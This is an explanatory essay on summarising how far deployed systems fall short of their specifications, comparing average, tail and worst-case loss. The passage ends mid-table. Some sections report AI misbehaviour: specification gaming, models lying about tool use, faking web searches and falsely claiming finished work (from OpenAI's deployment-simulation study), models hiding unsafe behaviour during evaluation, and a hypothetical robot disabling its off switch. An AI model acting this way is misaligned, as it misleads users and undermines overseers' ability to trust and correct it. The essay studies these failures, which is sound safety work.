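# Average loss and worst-case loss as measures of how far deployed systems fall short of their specifications

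## Losses, contingencies and the numbers that summarise them

A deployed system, such as a web service, a braking controller or a customer-service language model, sometimes behaves worse than its specification requires. Most of these lapses do little damage, but a few may do a great deal. To compare two systems, or decide whether one is fit for release, people need to summarise this damage in one or two numbers. The average loss is the mean damage over all situations, weighted by their probability. The worst-case loss is the damage in the single worst situation, however unlikely. The tail average falls between the two. It is the mean over the worst few situations, and bank regulators use it for trading risk. The choice of measure matters because two systems can rank in opposite orders under different measures.

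### From a specification to a loss

A specification is the set of stated requirements that a system must meet, and a shortfall is the gap between what the system did and what the specification required. For example, Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, uses a sample service that searches Shakespeare's works, with 100 milliseconds as a typical target for response time. If the team requires an answer to every request within 100 milliseconds, a request that takes 340 milliseconds has a shortfall of 240 milliseconds.

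The loss is a number for how bad the shortfall is, and the team has to choose how to calculate it. They could use the 240 milliseconds, count 1 for every late answer however late, or estimate the cost of losing customers who give up waiting. Any answer that arrives in time has a loss of zero, even one that arrives in 5 milliseconds, because beating the requirement doesn't lower the loss below zero.

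A contingency is the situation in which a system produces its output. It includes the request, the surroundings (such as how busy the servers are or whether a disk has just died) and any randomness in the output itself. That randomness hardly matters for a search service, but it matters a good deal for a language model, which picks its words partly at random. One prompt to a language model therefore covers many contingencies, since the model can give a harmless answer to the same question 999 times and a harmful one the next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) criticises current safety evaluations for searching for inputs that yield harmful outputs while disregarding the spread of outputs that a single input can yield.

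### Missing a specification and having the wrong one

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish two ways a service can fail. It may not comply with its specification, or the specification may not adequately describe the system's purpose. A loss in the sense above covers only non-compliance.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes between the task a designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system does. The shortfall is the gap between the proxy objective and what the system does. A flawed specification is a gap between the intended task and the proxy objective, and no summary of the loss repairs it.

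Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, use the story of King Midas to introduce "specification gaming", their term for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome (2020). Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and it does, including his food. Measured against his stated wish, the loss is zero in every contingency, so the average, the quantile, the tail average and the maximum are all zero, even though he cannot eat. The remedy is to rewrite the specification and compute the losses again.

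In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues describe learning systems that pursue an undesired goal even though their specification was correct. If such a system breaks a stated requirement, the loss is above zero and every average includes it, whatever the reason for the failure.

Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge that people may recognise a specification fault only from its consequences, and that failures can be "subjective and disputable". Two evaluators who disagree about what the specification required will disagree about the loss even before they choose how to summarise it.

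### Four summaries of the same losses

Let $\ell(s)$ be the loss in contingency $s$, $p(s)$ the probability of $s$, and $L$ the loss in a contingency drawn at random according to $p$.

**Average loss** is the mean over all contingencies, each weighted by its probability:

$$\text{average} = \sum_s p(s)\,\ell(s)$$

Google's chapter warns engineers against relying on average response times. In its example, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds, but 5% of requests take 20 times as long. If the times were exactly 50 and 1,000 milliseconds, the mean would be 97.5. The service would meet a target of "under 100 milliseconds on average", which the chapter offers as a possible objective, even though one request in twenty took a full second. This is partly because fast requests offset slow ones in the mean. Average loss avoids this problem by counting only the time by which requests exceed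 100 milliseconds. Here, 5% of requests overrun by 900 milliseconds, so the average loss is 45 milliseconds. But a service that overran by 45 milliseconds on every request would have the same average loss.

**The quantile** at level $\alpha$ is the smallest loss that the system stays at or below with probability at least $\alpha$:

$$q_\alpha = \min\{x : P(L \le x) \ge \alpha\}$$

At $\alpha = 99\%$, at most 1% of contingencies have a loss above the quantile. Google's chapter also gives an example of this, a requirement that 99% of calls finish in under 100 milliseconds, which the service just described would fail. People in finance call the quantile "value at risk". Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, point out that it is the smallest loss among the worst cases, and they find it strange that a risk manager would want to know that. Two portfolios can have the same quantile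 but very different losses beyond it.

**The tail average** at level $\alpha$ is the mean loss within the worst $1-\alpha$ of contingencies. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, writes it for losses from AI systems as an average of quantiles:

$$T_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 q_u\,du$$

The integral is easy to estimate from test results. Acerbi and Tasche's method is to sort the results and average the worst ones. With 10,000 results, the tail average at 99% is the mean of the worst 100. At level zero, it is the ordinary average of all the results.

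**Worst-case loss** is the largest loss over a stated set $S$ of contingencies:

$$\text{worst case} = \max_{s \in S}\,\ell(s)$$

This formula contains no probabilities, so the worst-case loss depends on what the set $S$ includes. If $S$ includes a severed cable, the search service never answers and the worst-case loss has no limit. The team has to say which requests, loads and breakdowns count, and Avižienis and colleagues likewise expect a specification to name the faults and the environment that a system must cope with. Published worst-case figures also depend on what was tested. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) reports average and worst-case results for AI models side by side, and builds the worst-case figure from the worst result on each test sample. That figure covers only what the pipeline tried, and a user may be able to provoke a much worse result.

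Finding a maximum or a quantile only requires ranking losses from mild to severe, but taking an average, over all losses or over the tail, requires deciding how many mild losses equal a severe one. Avižienis and colleagues define catastrophic failures as those whose cost is orders of magnitude, "or even incommensurably", higher than the benefit of correct service. If the harm really is incommensurable, it has no numerical value that can be included in an average.

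In finance, "expected shortfall" is a tail average, not the average of all shortfalls, as the name might suggest. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Market risk terminology*, part of the international rules for banks, defines it as the average of the losses that exceed the value at risk. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) shows that "conditional value at risk", or CVaR, is another name for it. Acerbi and Tasche use $\alpha$ for the size of the tail, such as 1%, whereas Perrier uses it for the level, such as 99%.

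### Two systems, five verdicts

Perrier remarks that adding an AI component to a workflow can lower average errors but introduce a small chance of catastrophic failure. Two hypothetical systems illustrate this trade-off. System A loses 1 unit on 2% of its tasks, while system B loses 10,000 units on one task in a million. Both meet their specification on all other tasks, with zero loss.

The average loss is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 for A and 0.000001 × 10,000 = 0.01 for B. A has zero loss on only 98% of tasks, so its 99% quantile is 1. B has zero loss on 99.9999% of tasks, so its 99% quantile is 0.

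A fails on 2% of tasks, so its worst 1% and worst 0.1% consist entirely of failures, and the tail average is 1 for both. B's worst 1% contains the one-in-a-million failure and otherwise only zero losses. All of B's average loss of 0.01 falls within that 1%, so the tail average is 0.01 divided by 0.01, or 1. For the worst 0.1%, the same loss is averaged over a tenth as many tasks, so the tail average rises to 10.

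| Measure | System A | System B | Worse system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.02 | 0.01 | A |
| 99% quantile | 1 | 0 | A |
| Tail average, worst 1% | 1 | 1 | neither |
| Tail average, worst 0.1% | 1 | 10 | B |
| Worst-case loss | 1 | 10,000 | B |

The ranking depends on the measure and, for the tail average, on the level chosen. Over the worst 5%, A's average loss is 0.4 and B's is 0.2, so A is worse, but the order reverses at exactly 1%. The quantile misses B's failure at every level up to 99.9999%. The overall average is sensitive to the loss someone assigned to the catastrophe. If that were 30,000 units instead of 10,000, B's average would be 0.03 and B would be worse on that measure too.

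The definition of the tail average needs care with systems like B. *SHARP* (2026), a scheme for scoring the social harms of language models, averages all losses at or above the quantile. B's 99% quantile is zero and no task has a loss below zero, so this formula would average over all tasks and give 0.01. The Basel wording, taken literally, covers only losses *above* the quantile, which for B means the failures alone, and gives 10,000. The correct value is 1. Acerbi and Tasche explain that the competing definitions agree when losses vary continuously but can differ when many cases share exactly the same loss. The difference may be slight on finely graded scores. But a system that nearly always meets its specification has a loss of exactly zero in nearly all cases, so only the integral above or the sort-and-average recipe is safe for it.

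All these figures assume that somebody knows the true probabilities. An evaluator has only a test. Suppose the evaluator runs 10,000 tasks, each an independent draw from the tasks the system will meet in use. A will fail about 200 times, and the estimate of its average loss will land close to 0.02. The chance that B does not fail at all is

$$(1 - 0.000001)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.01} \approx 0.99$$

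In 99 tests out of 100, B does not fail, and the evaluator estimates its average loss, tail average and maximum loss as zero. In the remaining test, B almost always fails exactly once, and the estimated average is 1, a hundred times the true value of 0.01. No possible result of this test gives an estimate close to the true average. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes the same difficulty with language-model workflows that answer correctly on most runs and occasionally produce a severe numerical error. Each run takes several model calls, so the budget often limits how reliably an evaluator can measure such errors.

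Some people judge A and B by total damage. Over a billion tasks, A loses about 20 million units and B about 10 million, so by this measure B is the better system. The usual practice of testing a model on a separate set of data also measures average performance, as DeepMind (2019) noted while calling for acceptable worst-case performance as well. Others hold that some losses are too large for any number of successes to offset. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, applies this view to AI alignment. He says alignment must bound the worst outcomes, whereas mainstream evaluation reports the average case, because even a 0.1% risk of failure could hide an existential catastrophe. Those who prefer the tail average want a measure that reflects how bad the bad cases are without depending on the single worst one. These groups disagree about three questions of fact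 at least as much as they disagree about values. The first is how much of the total loss comes from rare events, because if most of it does, an accurate average is already mostly a measure of the tail. The second is whether testing can estimate rare failures at all before a system goes into use. The third is whether failures are independent chance events, so that B's thousand or so failures in a billion tasks would be spread over months, or whether a single fault could cause them all in one afternoon.

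## The case for average loss

Expected total damage is the average loss multiplied by the number of tasks, whether or not the failures are independent. Minimizing expected total damage therefore means minimizing the average loss. Defenders of the average argue that it hides disasters among thousands of harmless results, as critics often complain, only when someone has assigned the disaster too small a loss. They add that a developer can forecast an average before release and check it afterwards, which is much harder with a maximum.

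### Catastrophes inside the average

Expected utility theory is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. The decision-maker gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), weights each number by the outcome's probability, and chooses the act with the highest sum. If utility is the negative of loss, that act has the lowest average loss.

The best-known argument for the rule comes from a mathematician and an economist, von Neumann and Morgenstern, who added a derivation of utility from axioms to the second edition of their book on game theory. In its usual modern form, their theorem starts from four conditions on a person's preferences between gambles:

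- The person can compare any two gambles.
- The preferences never run in a circle.
- If the person ranks three outcomes as best, middling and worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middling one (continuity).
- Replacing a prize in a gamble with something equally good leaves the whole gamble equally good (independence).

Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if minimising the average of some loss.

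Suppose system A loses 1 unit on 2% of its tasks, and system B loses 10,000 units on one task in a million. Their operator thinks that losing 1 unit for certain is as bad as a 1-in-10,000 chance of B's catastrophe. In this theory, that is what it means to value the catastrophe at 10,000 units. By independence, the operator can replace each of A's small losses with the equally bad gamble. A is then as bad as a system with a 2% × 1/10,000 chance of the catastrophe on each task, or one in 500,000. B's chance is one in a million. The catastrophe is now the only possible loss in the comparison, and B is half as likely to cause it, so B is better. The argument works even if the operator runs each system only once.

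An operator who still prefers A must think the catastrophe is worse than 10,000 units. The two averages are equal if the catastrophe's loss is 20,000 units, and A has the lower average if it is greater. On this view, preferring A is a reason to correct the loss assigned to the catastrophe and recompute the averages.

Calculating an average loss requires knowing how much worse one outcome is than another, not just how they rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If being dry without an umbrella is worth 10, being dry with one 5 and getting wet 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the values are instead 8, 4 and 2, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. The outcomes rank the same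 in both cases, but the better choice changes. A safety team that only labels harms "low", "medium" and "high" therefore can't yet calculate an average loss.

The loss measures how bad an outcome is, which can depend on more than the amount of money lost. The same entry recounts Daniel Bernoulli's observation from 1738 that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper should not. A million-dollar bill might likewise bankrupt one operator and barely affect another. Someone who dislikes large financial losses out of proportion to their size can build that dislike into the loss and still use the average.

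The encyclopedia's companion entry on rival theories, also titled *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls this the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that nobody can compare, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion. Continuity is the condition that matters most for catastrophes. A person who would accept no chance of a catastrophe, however tiny, to avoid a trivial loss violates continuity. If someone holds this view about human extinction, for example, no finite loss can represent their view, so they disagree with averaging itself.

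Evaluators usually average loss over single tasks, which also assumes that the losses on different tasks add up. The theorem doesn't supply this assumption, because its outcomes are complete outcomes. If a thousand failures in one afternoon do more harm than a thousand spread over months, the evaluator should assign the loss to the afternoon as a whole.

### Totals over many tasks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes long-run arguments, which defend maximizing expected utility on the grounds that it does well over many repetitions. These arguments are less general than the arguments from axioms but easier to believe, since an operator can see the total in the accounts.

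Let $\mu$ be the average loss per task and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Over $n$ independent tasks, the total has mean $n\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. The spread grows more slowly than the mean, so as a fraction of the mean it shrinks:

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{n}}{n\mu} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu\sqrt{n}}$$

For A, $\sigma$ is 0.14, and for B it is 10.

| Tasks | A: expected total | A: standard deviation | B: expected total | B: standard deviation |
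|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20,000 | 140 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 20 million | 4,400 | 10 million | 320,000 |

Over a billion tasks, the operator can treat both average losses as nearly fixed, and B's is half of A's. Over a million tasks, only A's average is nearly fixed. B then has a 37% chance of no failures and an 8% chance of three or more, which would make its total loss larger than A's. B has the better average in both rows, but with a million tasks the operator's actual loss from B still depends on a handful of events. Where very large losses are common enough to dominate the total, the average takes even more tasks to stabilize.

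The long-run argument for average loss suits a large provider, or a government that cares about the combined damage from many small operators. It suits an operator much less if one failure could end the business, because the later successes that were supposed to offset the failure would never happen. The argument also assumes that losses on different tasks are independent. If they aren't, the expected total stays the same, but the actual total may be far from it even after a billion tasks.

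### Low stakes and retraining

Both arguments so far assume the system is fixed. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has described a setting in which developers keep retraining the system and average performance is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This excludes, for example, situations in which AI systems could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

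Christiano's formal version compares the system with a reference system that behaves as its makers intend. At step $t$ the system outputs $y_t$ and the reference system would output $y_t^*$. Let $U_t(y)$ be the value people can expect if the system outputs $y$ at that step and behaves as intended ever after. Because $U_t$ assumes good behaviour from the next step on, the difference $U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)$ isolates the damage done by one decision, and the differences add up to the total damage. The theory of online learning, which studies systems that learn while in use, calls this total the regret. Christiano's goal over $T$ decisions is

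$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big) \;\le\; C\,\rho\,k\sqrt{T}$$

Here $\rho$ is the most that one output can change the expected value, $k$ is the number of decisions before training catches up with new data, and $C$ is a constant.

Total regret may keep growing, but its bound grows only with the square root of $T$, so regret per decision is at most $C\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks towards zero. If $C = 1$, $\rho = 1$ unit and $k = 100$ decisions, the bound is 0.1 units per decision after a million decisions and 0.01 after a hundred million. If one decision could do 10,000 units of damage, the same bounds would be 1,000 and 100 units per decision, which are too large to be reassuring. Christiano says the bound is meaningful only when $\rho k$, the total damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

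Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, can achieve this because each update moves the system a small step towards whatever would have done better on recent data. If the system keeps doing worse than a fixed reference, the updates keep moving it towards that reference, so it can't go on falling behind at the same rate. Large steps close the distance quickly but overreact to single decisions. A step size that balances these two effects gives a total excess loss that grows with $\sqrt{T}$.

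The reasoning holds even when inputs change. Suppose a shop releases a new product that its customer-service model wasn't trained on. The model may answer every question about the product wrongly until the shop retrains it on those questions, adding at most $\rho k$ to the total loss before the first correction can take effect. A change in inputs adds loss only while the model adapts, and in a low-stakes setting that loss is small. Developers don't have to find every awkward question in advance, since they can train on the questions customers ask.

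The guarantee is weaker for real systems than the formula implies. The $\sqrt{T}$ result holds for convex losses, roughly those shaped like a single bowl, and the losses of neural networks aren't convex. Christiano expects a similar result relative to the best model that training can find, but his argument is heuristic. Developers also need to measure the damage correctly, because retraining can't correct a loss that nobody records, and the consequences of some decisions appear only years later. Christiano warns that a low-stakes world could still go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

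He proposed the setting as a cleaner part of the alignment problem to work on first, with catastrophes treated separately. It therefore justifies using average loss for a search engine or a shopping assistant only if $\rho k$ is small, and it gives no reason to think that $\rho k$ is small for a system with access to a power grid.

### Forecasting misbehaviour from past conversations

A developer who relies on averages needs a way to estimate them before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI tried on four releases of its GPT-5 series. It estimates prevalence, meaning how often a given misbehaviour occurs in ordinary use. It has five steps:

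1. Draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had been tracking.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, and count how many of the new replies show it. The resulting rate is the forecast.
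5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Testers often choose prompts because they are likely to cause trouble. Such prompts can show that a failure is possible, but they don't directly show how often it happens in ordinary use. Testers can estimate that frequency from a uniform sample of real conversations with the old model, provided that the new model's users behave much like the old model's. Real conversations also contain fewer signs that the model is being tested.

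The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information removed. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models, and about 200,000 from each of the others. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. The sample excluded business customers, API use, and any conversation with an attached file. Another model graded the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were forms of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine were forms of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool.

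Forecast and observed rates agreed well, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of a category and a release. Because the rates ranged from about one to several hundred per 100,000 replies, this mostly shows that the method can distinguish common misbehaviours from rare ones. A developer deciding on a release also wants to know what will change.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test set of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. In the 13 cases where the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 12 times and the test set 7 times. Three of the test set's six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed on its prompts, so it could not predict a change. With smaller changes included,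 the gap narrowed to 20 of 27 for the simulation and 16 of 27 for the test set.

A harder comparison is with the simple forecast that each category's rate will stay where it was in the last release. The team preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average. It did well on lying about tools, where it forecast 198.2 cases per 100,000 replies and the team later observed 206.8, compared with 65.0 for the previous model. It did badly on fabricated facts, where it forecast 127.2 and the observed rate was 322.3, much closer to the old rate of 267.7.

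The simulation did better in categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, winning 8 of 11. But a developer learns which categories those are only after release. The simulation seems useful as a warning of change but less reliable for predicting the exact rate.

The simulation's largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Using the previous release's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about three. The team traces most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real service. It calculates that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging,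 but the team made the calculation after the fact, and it accepts that errors as large as those observed limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also not purely advance forecasts. The team improved its simulation after the model's release and updated the registered forecasts on 20 April 2026, a day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. It later corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures. One was a typing error that put the previous model's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look more accurate than it was. We know about these problems because the team could later compare its numerical forecasts with other numbers.

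Outsiders can do a rougher version of the check. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, but the WildChat forecasts were still right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would behave better.

OpenAI's announcement *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method can't be expected to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies contains one case on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. Discovering a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than measuring a known one. For the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, OpenAI calculated a discovery threshold of about one in 35,000, assuming that its automatic search never misses a behaviour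 that occurs at least ten times.

System B fails once in a million tasks, well below both limits. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss. OpenAI presents the method as a complement to adversarial testing and to targeted work on rare, severe risks.

### From prevalence to average loss

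Even a perfect forecast of prevalence isn't yet an average loss. Prevalence counts a reply that helps with a violent crime as one case, and a reply that pretends to have run a search as one case too. If $r_c$ is the prevalence of category $c$ and $w_c$ is the average loss per case, then

$$\text{average loss} = \sum_c w_c\,r_c$$

Adding up the prevalences gives the average loss only if every case is equally severe. In the GPT-5.4 figures, four categories of dishonesty (fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, false claims of finished work, and lying about tools) make up 72% of the sum, while extremism makes up 0.3%. An unweighted total therefore mostly measures everyday dishonesty.

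One reply is to choose weights for the different kinds of harm, which expected utility theory requires anyway. A company that releases one model instead of another has already traded one kind of harm against another, and stating the weights lets other people dispute that tradeoff.

The problem is that the total depends heavily on the weights. The table below shows weighted totals per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 and its predecessor GPT-5.2, calculated from the rates that Williams and colleagues report and three hypothetical sets of weights. Every category not named has a weight of 1.

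| Weights | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1,206 | 1,222 | 1,444 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing × 100 | 3,681 | 2,796 | 3,018 |
| Extremism × 1,000 | 2,105 | 2,520 | 6,040 |

With equal weights, GPT-5.4 is about 20% worse than GPT-5.2. If help with violent wrongdoing gets 100 times the weight of the other categories, GPT-5.4 is better, and the order changes at a weight of about 27. If extremism instead gets 1,000 times the weight, GPT-5.4 is nearly three times as bad as GPT-5.2. Reasonable people could defend any of these three weightings.

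Weighting also magnifies errors in the forecast. The forecast total for GPT-5.4 was 15% too low with equal weights, but with the heavy weight on extremism, the observed total was 2.4 times the forecast, because the simulation predicted 1.3 cases of extremism per 100,000 replies and the team observed 4.6. The categories that deserve the largest weights are often the rarest, so their rates are based on the fewest cases. For example, unsafe help with self-harm fell from 5.1 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 3.7 for GPT-5.4, and a weight of about 170 on that category would make GPT-5.4 the better model. But the GPT-5.2 figure is based on roughly ten cases, if each conversation contributed one reply, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

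Using a single weight for each category is a simplification. "Non-violent wrongdoing" covers every illegal act without direct physical violence, from petty fraud to large-scale theft, and the average loss per case may depend on a few extreme cases missing from the sample.

Severity weights cannot be applied to misbehaviour below the detection limit, because it has no measured rate. A misbehaviour that occurs just under once in 200,000 replies adds almost 0.5 cases per 100,000. If each case were about 2,900 times as bad as an ordinary one, this behaviour alone would add as much loss as all 20 measured categories of GPT-5.4 combined, when those categories are weighted equally.

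## The case for worst-case loss

Calculating an average loss requires a probability for every contingency, but often nobody has measured the probabilities of the rarest failures. Supporters of worst-case loss therefore argue that an operator who doesn't know how often a disaster will happen should ask how bad it could be, especially if nobody could undo it. The difficulty with this approach is deciding which disasters to include.

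### Choosing without probabilities

The standard rule for this situation, minimax, comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. The decision-maker works out the largest average loss that each option could have, and picks the option for which that figure is smallest. If $\theta$ is the unknown state of the world, $\delta$ is an option, and $R(\theta,\delta)$ is the average loss of that option when $\theta$ is the true state, the rule is

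$$\min_{\delta}\,\max_{\theta}\,R(\theta,\delta)$$

Within each state, minimax still averages over chance events with known probabilities. It takes a maximum only over the states, whose probabilities are unknown.

System A, from the earlier examples, has an average loss of 0.02. Suppose system B loses its 10,000 units whenever a customer makes a particular unusual request. If one task in a million contains that request, B's average loss is 0.01 and B is better. But if the operator knows only that the rate is at most one in 10,000, B's average loss could be anything from 0 to 1. An operator using minimax compares A's 0.02 with B's maximum of 1 and chooses A.

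The two systems have the same average loss at a rate of two in a million. An operator who compares averages has to choose between them by guessing whether the true rate is above or below that figure. If the operator chooses A, they know that the average loss will be 0.02 at every rate in the range.

Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, showed that a statistical decision can be treated as a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. Wald also proved, in a paper of the same title, that minimax solutions exist under fairly weak conditions. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Minimax Procedures* describe the opponent as an imaginary player called Nature, who sets the probabilities of the states after learning what the statistician has chosen. The probabilities that do the most damage are called "least favourable". In many problems, the minimax option also has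 the lowest average loss under the least favourable probabilities. Using minimax in these problems amounts to averaging with very pessimistic probabilities, and the dispute is about whether pessimism is a good substitute for missing information.

The minimax rule, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss, can be wasteful. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Minimax statistical procedure*, the rule is useful when there is no prior information about the state, but it doesn't always lead to a reasonable conclusion. Suppose one option has an average loss of 0.021 in a single state and zero in a thousand others, while another has an average loss of 0.02 in all 1,001. Minimax favours the second, although most people would choose the first unless they had some reason to expect the one bad state.

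### Losses that nobody can repay

Some supporters of worst-case loss think they know the probabilities. They argue that no later gains can make up for a loss that ends the sequence of tasks.

Suppose an investment has a 99% chance of gaining 10% each day and a 1% chance of losing everything. Its average value grows by 8.9% a day, and after a year it is about 33 trillion times the starting sum. But the chance that an investor has anything left by then is $0.99^{365}$, or about 2.6%. The average comes entirely from these few lucky investors, and someone with only one fortune to invest will almost certainly lose it.

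A defender of average loss can reply that the investor should assign a larger loss to ruin, so that the average also favours refusing the gamble. This works for a private fortune, where the investor can say how bad ruin would be, but less well for the permanent loss of human control over AI, because people disagree enormously about how bad that would be and nobody can check the answer afterwards. Supporters of worst-case loss would rather prevent such an outcome than argue over how large a loss to assign to it.

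Navaie applies this reasoning to the evidence that researchers should demand. Engineers can often test a machine until it breaks, but nobody can ethically do that when the failure might be catastrophic for civilisation. Researchers therefore have to rely on sparse, indirect evidence to show that a failure won't happen, and some models may hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation. Navaie concludes that the more severe and irreversible a possible failure is, the stronger the evidence for a safety claim should be.

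His main example is commercial aviation, where US guidance sets a design target of less than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. He doesn't propose that number for AI, which lacks aviation's accident statistics, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions. He also accepts that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose system is safe, since its possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited.

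The aviation example supports a weaker conclusion than "minimise the worst case". The worst case for an airliner is a crash that kills everyone on board, and the target permits that outcome as long as it is rare enough. Navaie asks for bounds on both the probability and the magnitude of the worst outcomes. His argument is therefore a strong objection to reporting only averages, but it doesn't justify ignoring probabilities.

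Navaie also checked ten alignment papers for worst-case or adversarial results and found them in four. He coded the papers alone, as a pilot for a larger study, and the 95% confidence interval for the proportion is 17% to 69%.

### Benign and malign failures

The requirement that a system never fail badly on any input may be impossible to meet. Paul Christiano, who also described the low-stakes setting in which average performance is enough, has suggested applying it to only some kinds of failure. In 2018 he distinguished benign failures from malign ones.

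In a benign failure, the system performs poorly because it meets a situation it can't handle. It may behave erratically, or an attacker may exploit it. A delivery robot that stops in the road because it has never encountered snow is one example. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended, as when a delivery robot disables its off switch so that it can finish its deliveries.

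Christiano thinks that eliminating every benign failure is neither necessary nor possible. Benign failures can do great damage where the stakes are high, as human incompetence can, but they don't systematically push events against human interests. He is more hopeful about eliminating malign failures, partly because a network becomes competent only at things it practises in training. A malign failure requires competence, so it has to rely on parts of the network that were active during training. Researchers may be able to find signs of it by studying the network's internal workings on ordinary training data, even if they never find the input that triggers it.

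The boundary between incompetence and malign failure isn't always clear. Christiano gives the example of a system that predicts what a person wants and then searches every possible strategy for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the search may find a strategy that exploits the error. The mistake was mere incompetence, but the result works against the person as a malign failure would.

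He also explains why searching for failures may never be enough. Suppose it takes $2^N$ seconds to find the $N$th failure. Developers would find about 24 failures in a year, and only about four more if they searched for ten years. A widely used system will encounter far more situations than its developers can test, so some of the failures they missed will occur in use.

### Which contingencies count

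The set of contingencies behind a worst-case loss is awkward to choose for a language model, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it normally gives every token in its vocabulary some probability above zero, then picks one at random. The probability of a whole text $y$ in answer to a query $x$ is the product of these probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_i P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

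If a model gives every token in a text a positive probability, the whole text has a positive probability. For a harmful text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one in a million, that probability is $10^{-600}$. Nobody will ever see the model write this text, but it is still a possible output. If the worst-case loss is taken over every possible output, it is the loss from the worst text anyone could write, which is the same for a carefully trained model and a carelessly trained one. The exceptions are systems whose developers make some outputs impossible by blocking unlikely tokens or filtering the finished text.

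An evaluator can avoid this problem by taking the maximum over queries only. For each query in a stated set $X$, the evaluator averages the loss over the answers that the model might give, then reports the highest average:

$$\max_{x \in X}\,\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

This is close to Wald's approach. The evaluator averages over the model's randomness because its probabilities are known, but nobody knows which queries people will send.

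Another option is to ignore any failure whose probability is below a threshold, say 1%, on every query. The evaluator then looks for the most severe failure with an elicitation probability above that threshold. The elicitation probability is the chance that one fixed query produces the failure when the model samples its answer.

These versions can rank models differently. Suppose the worst text any model could write has a loss of 10,000. On its worst query, model C writes such a text once in 1,000 answers and otherwise answers well. Model D always gives an answer with a loss of 50 on its worst query, and its chance of writing the worst text is negligible.

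| Measure | Model C | Model D | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss over all possible outputs | 10,000 | 10,000 | neither |
| Worst query, answers averaged | 10 | 50 | D |
| Worst failure with a probability above 1% | 0 | 50 | D |
| Worst failure with a probability above 0.01% | 10,000 | 50 | C |

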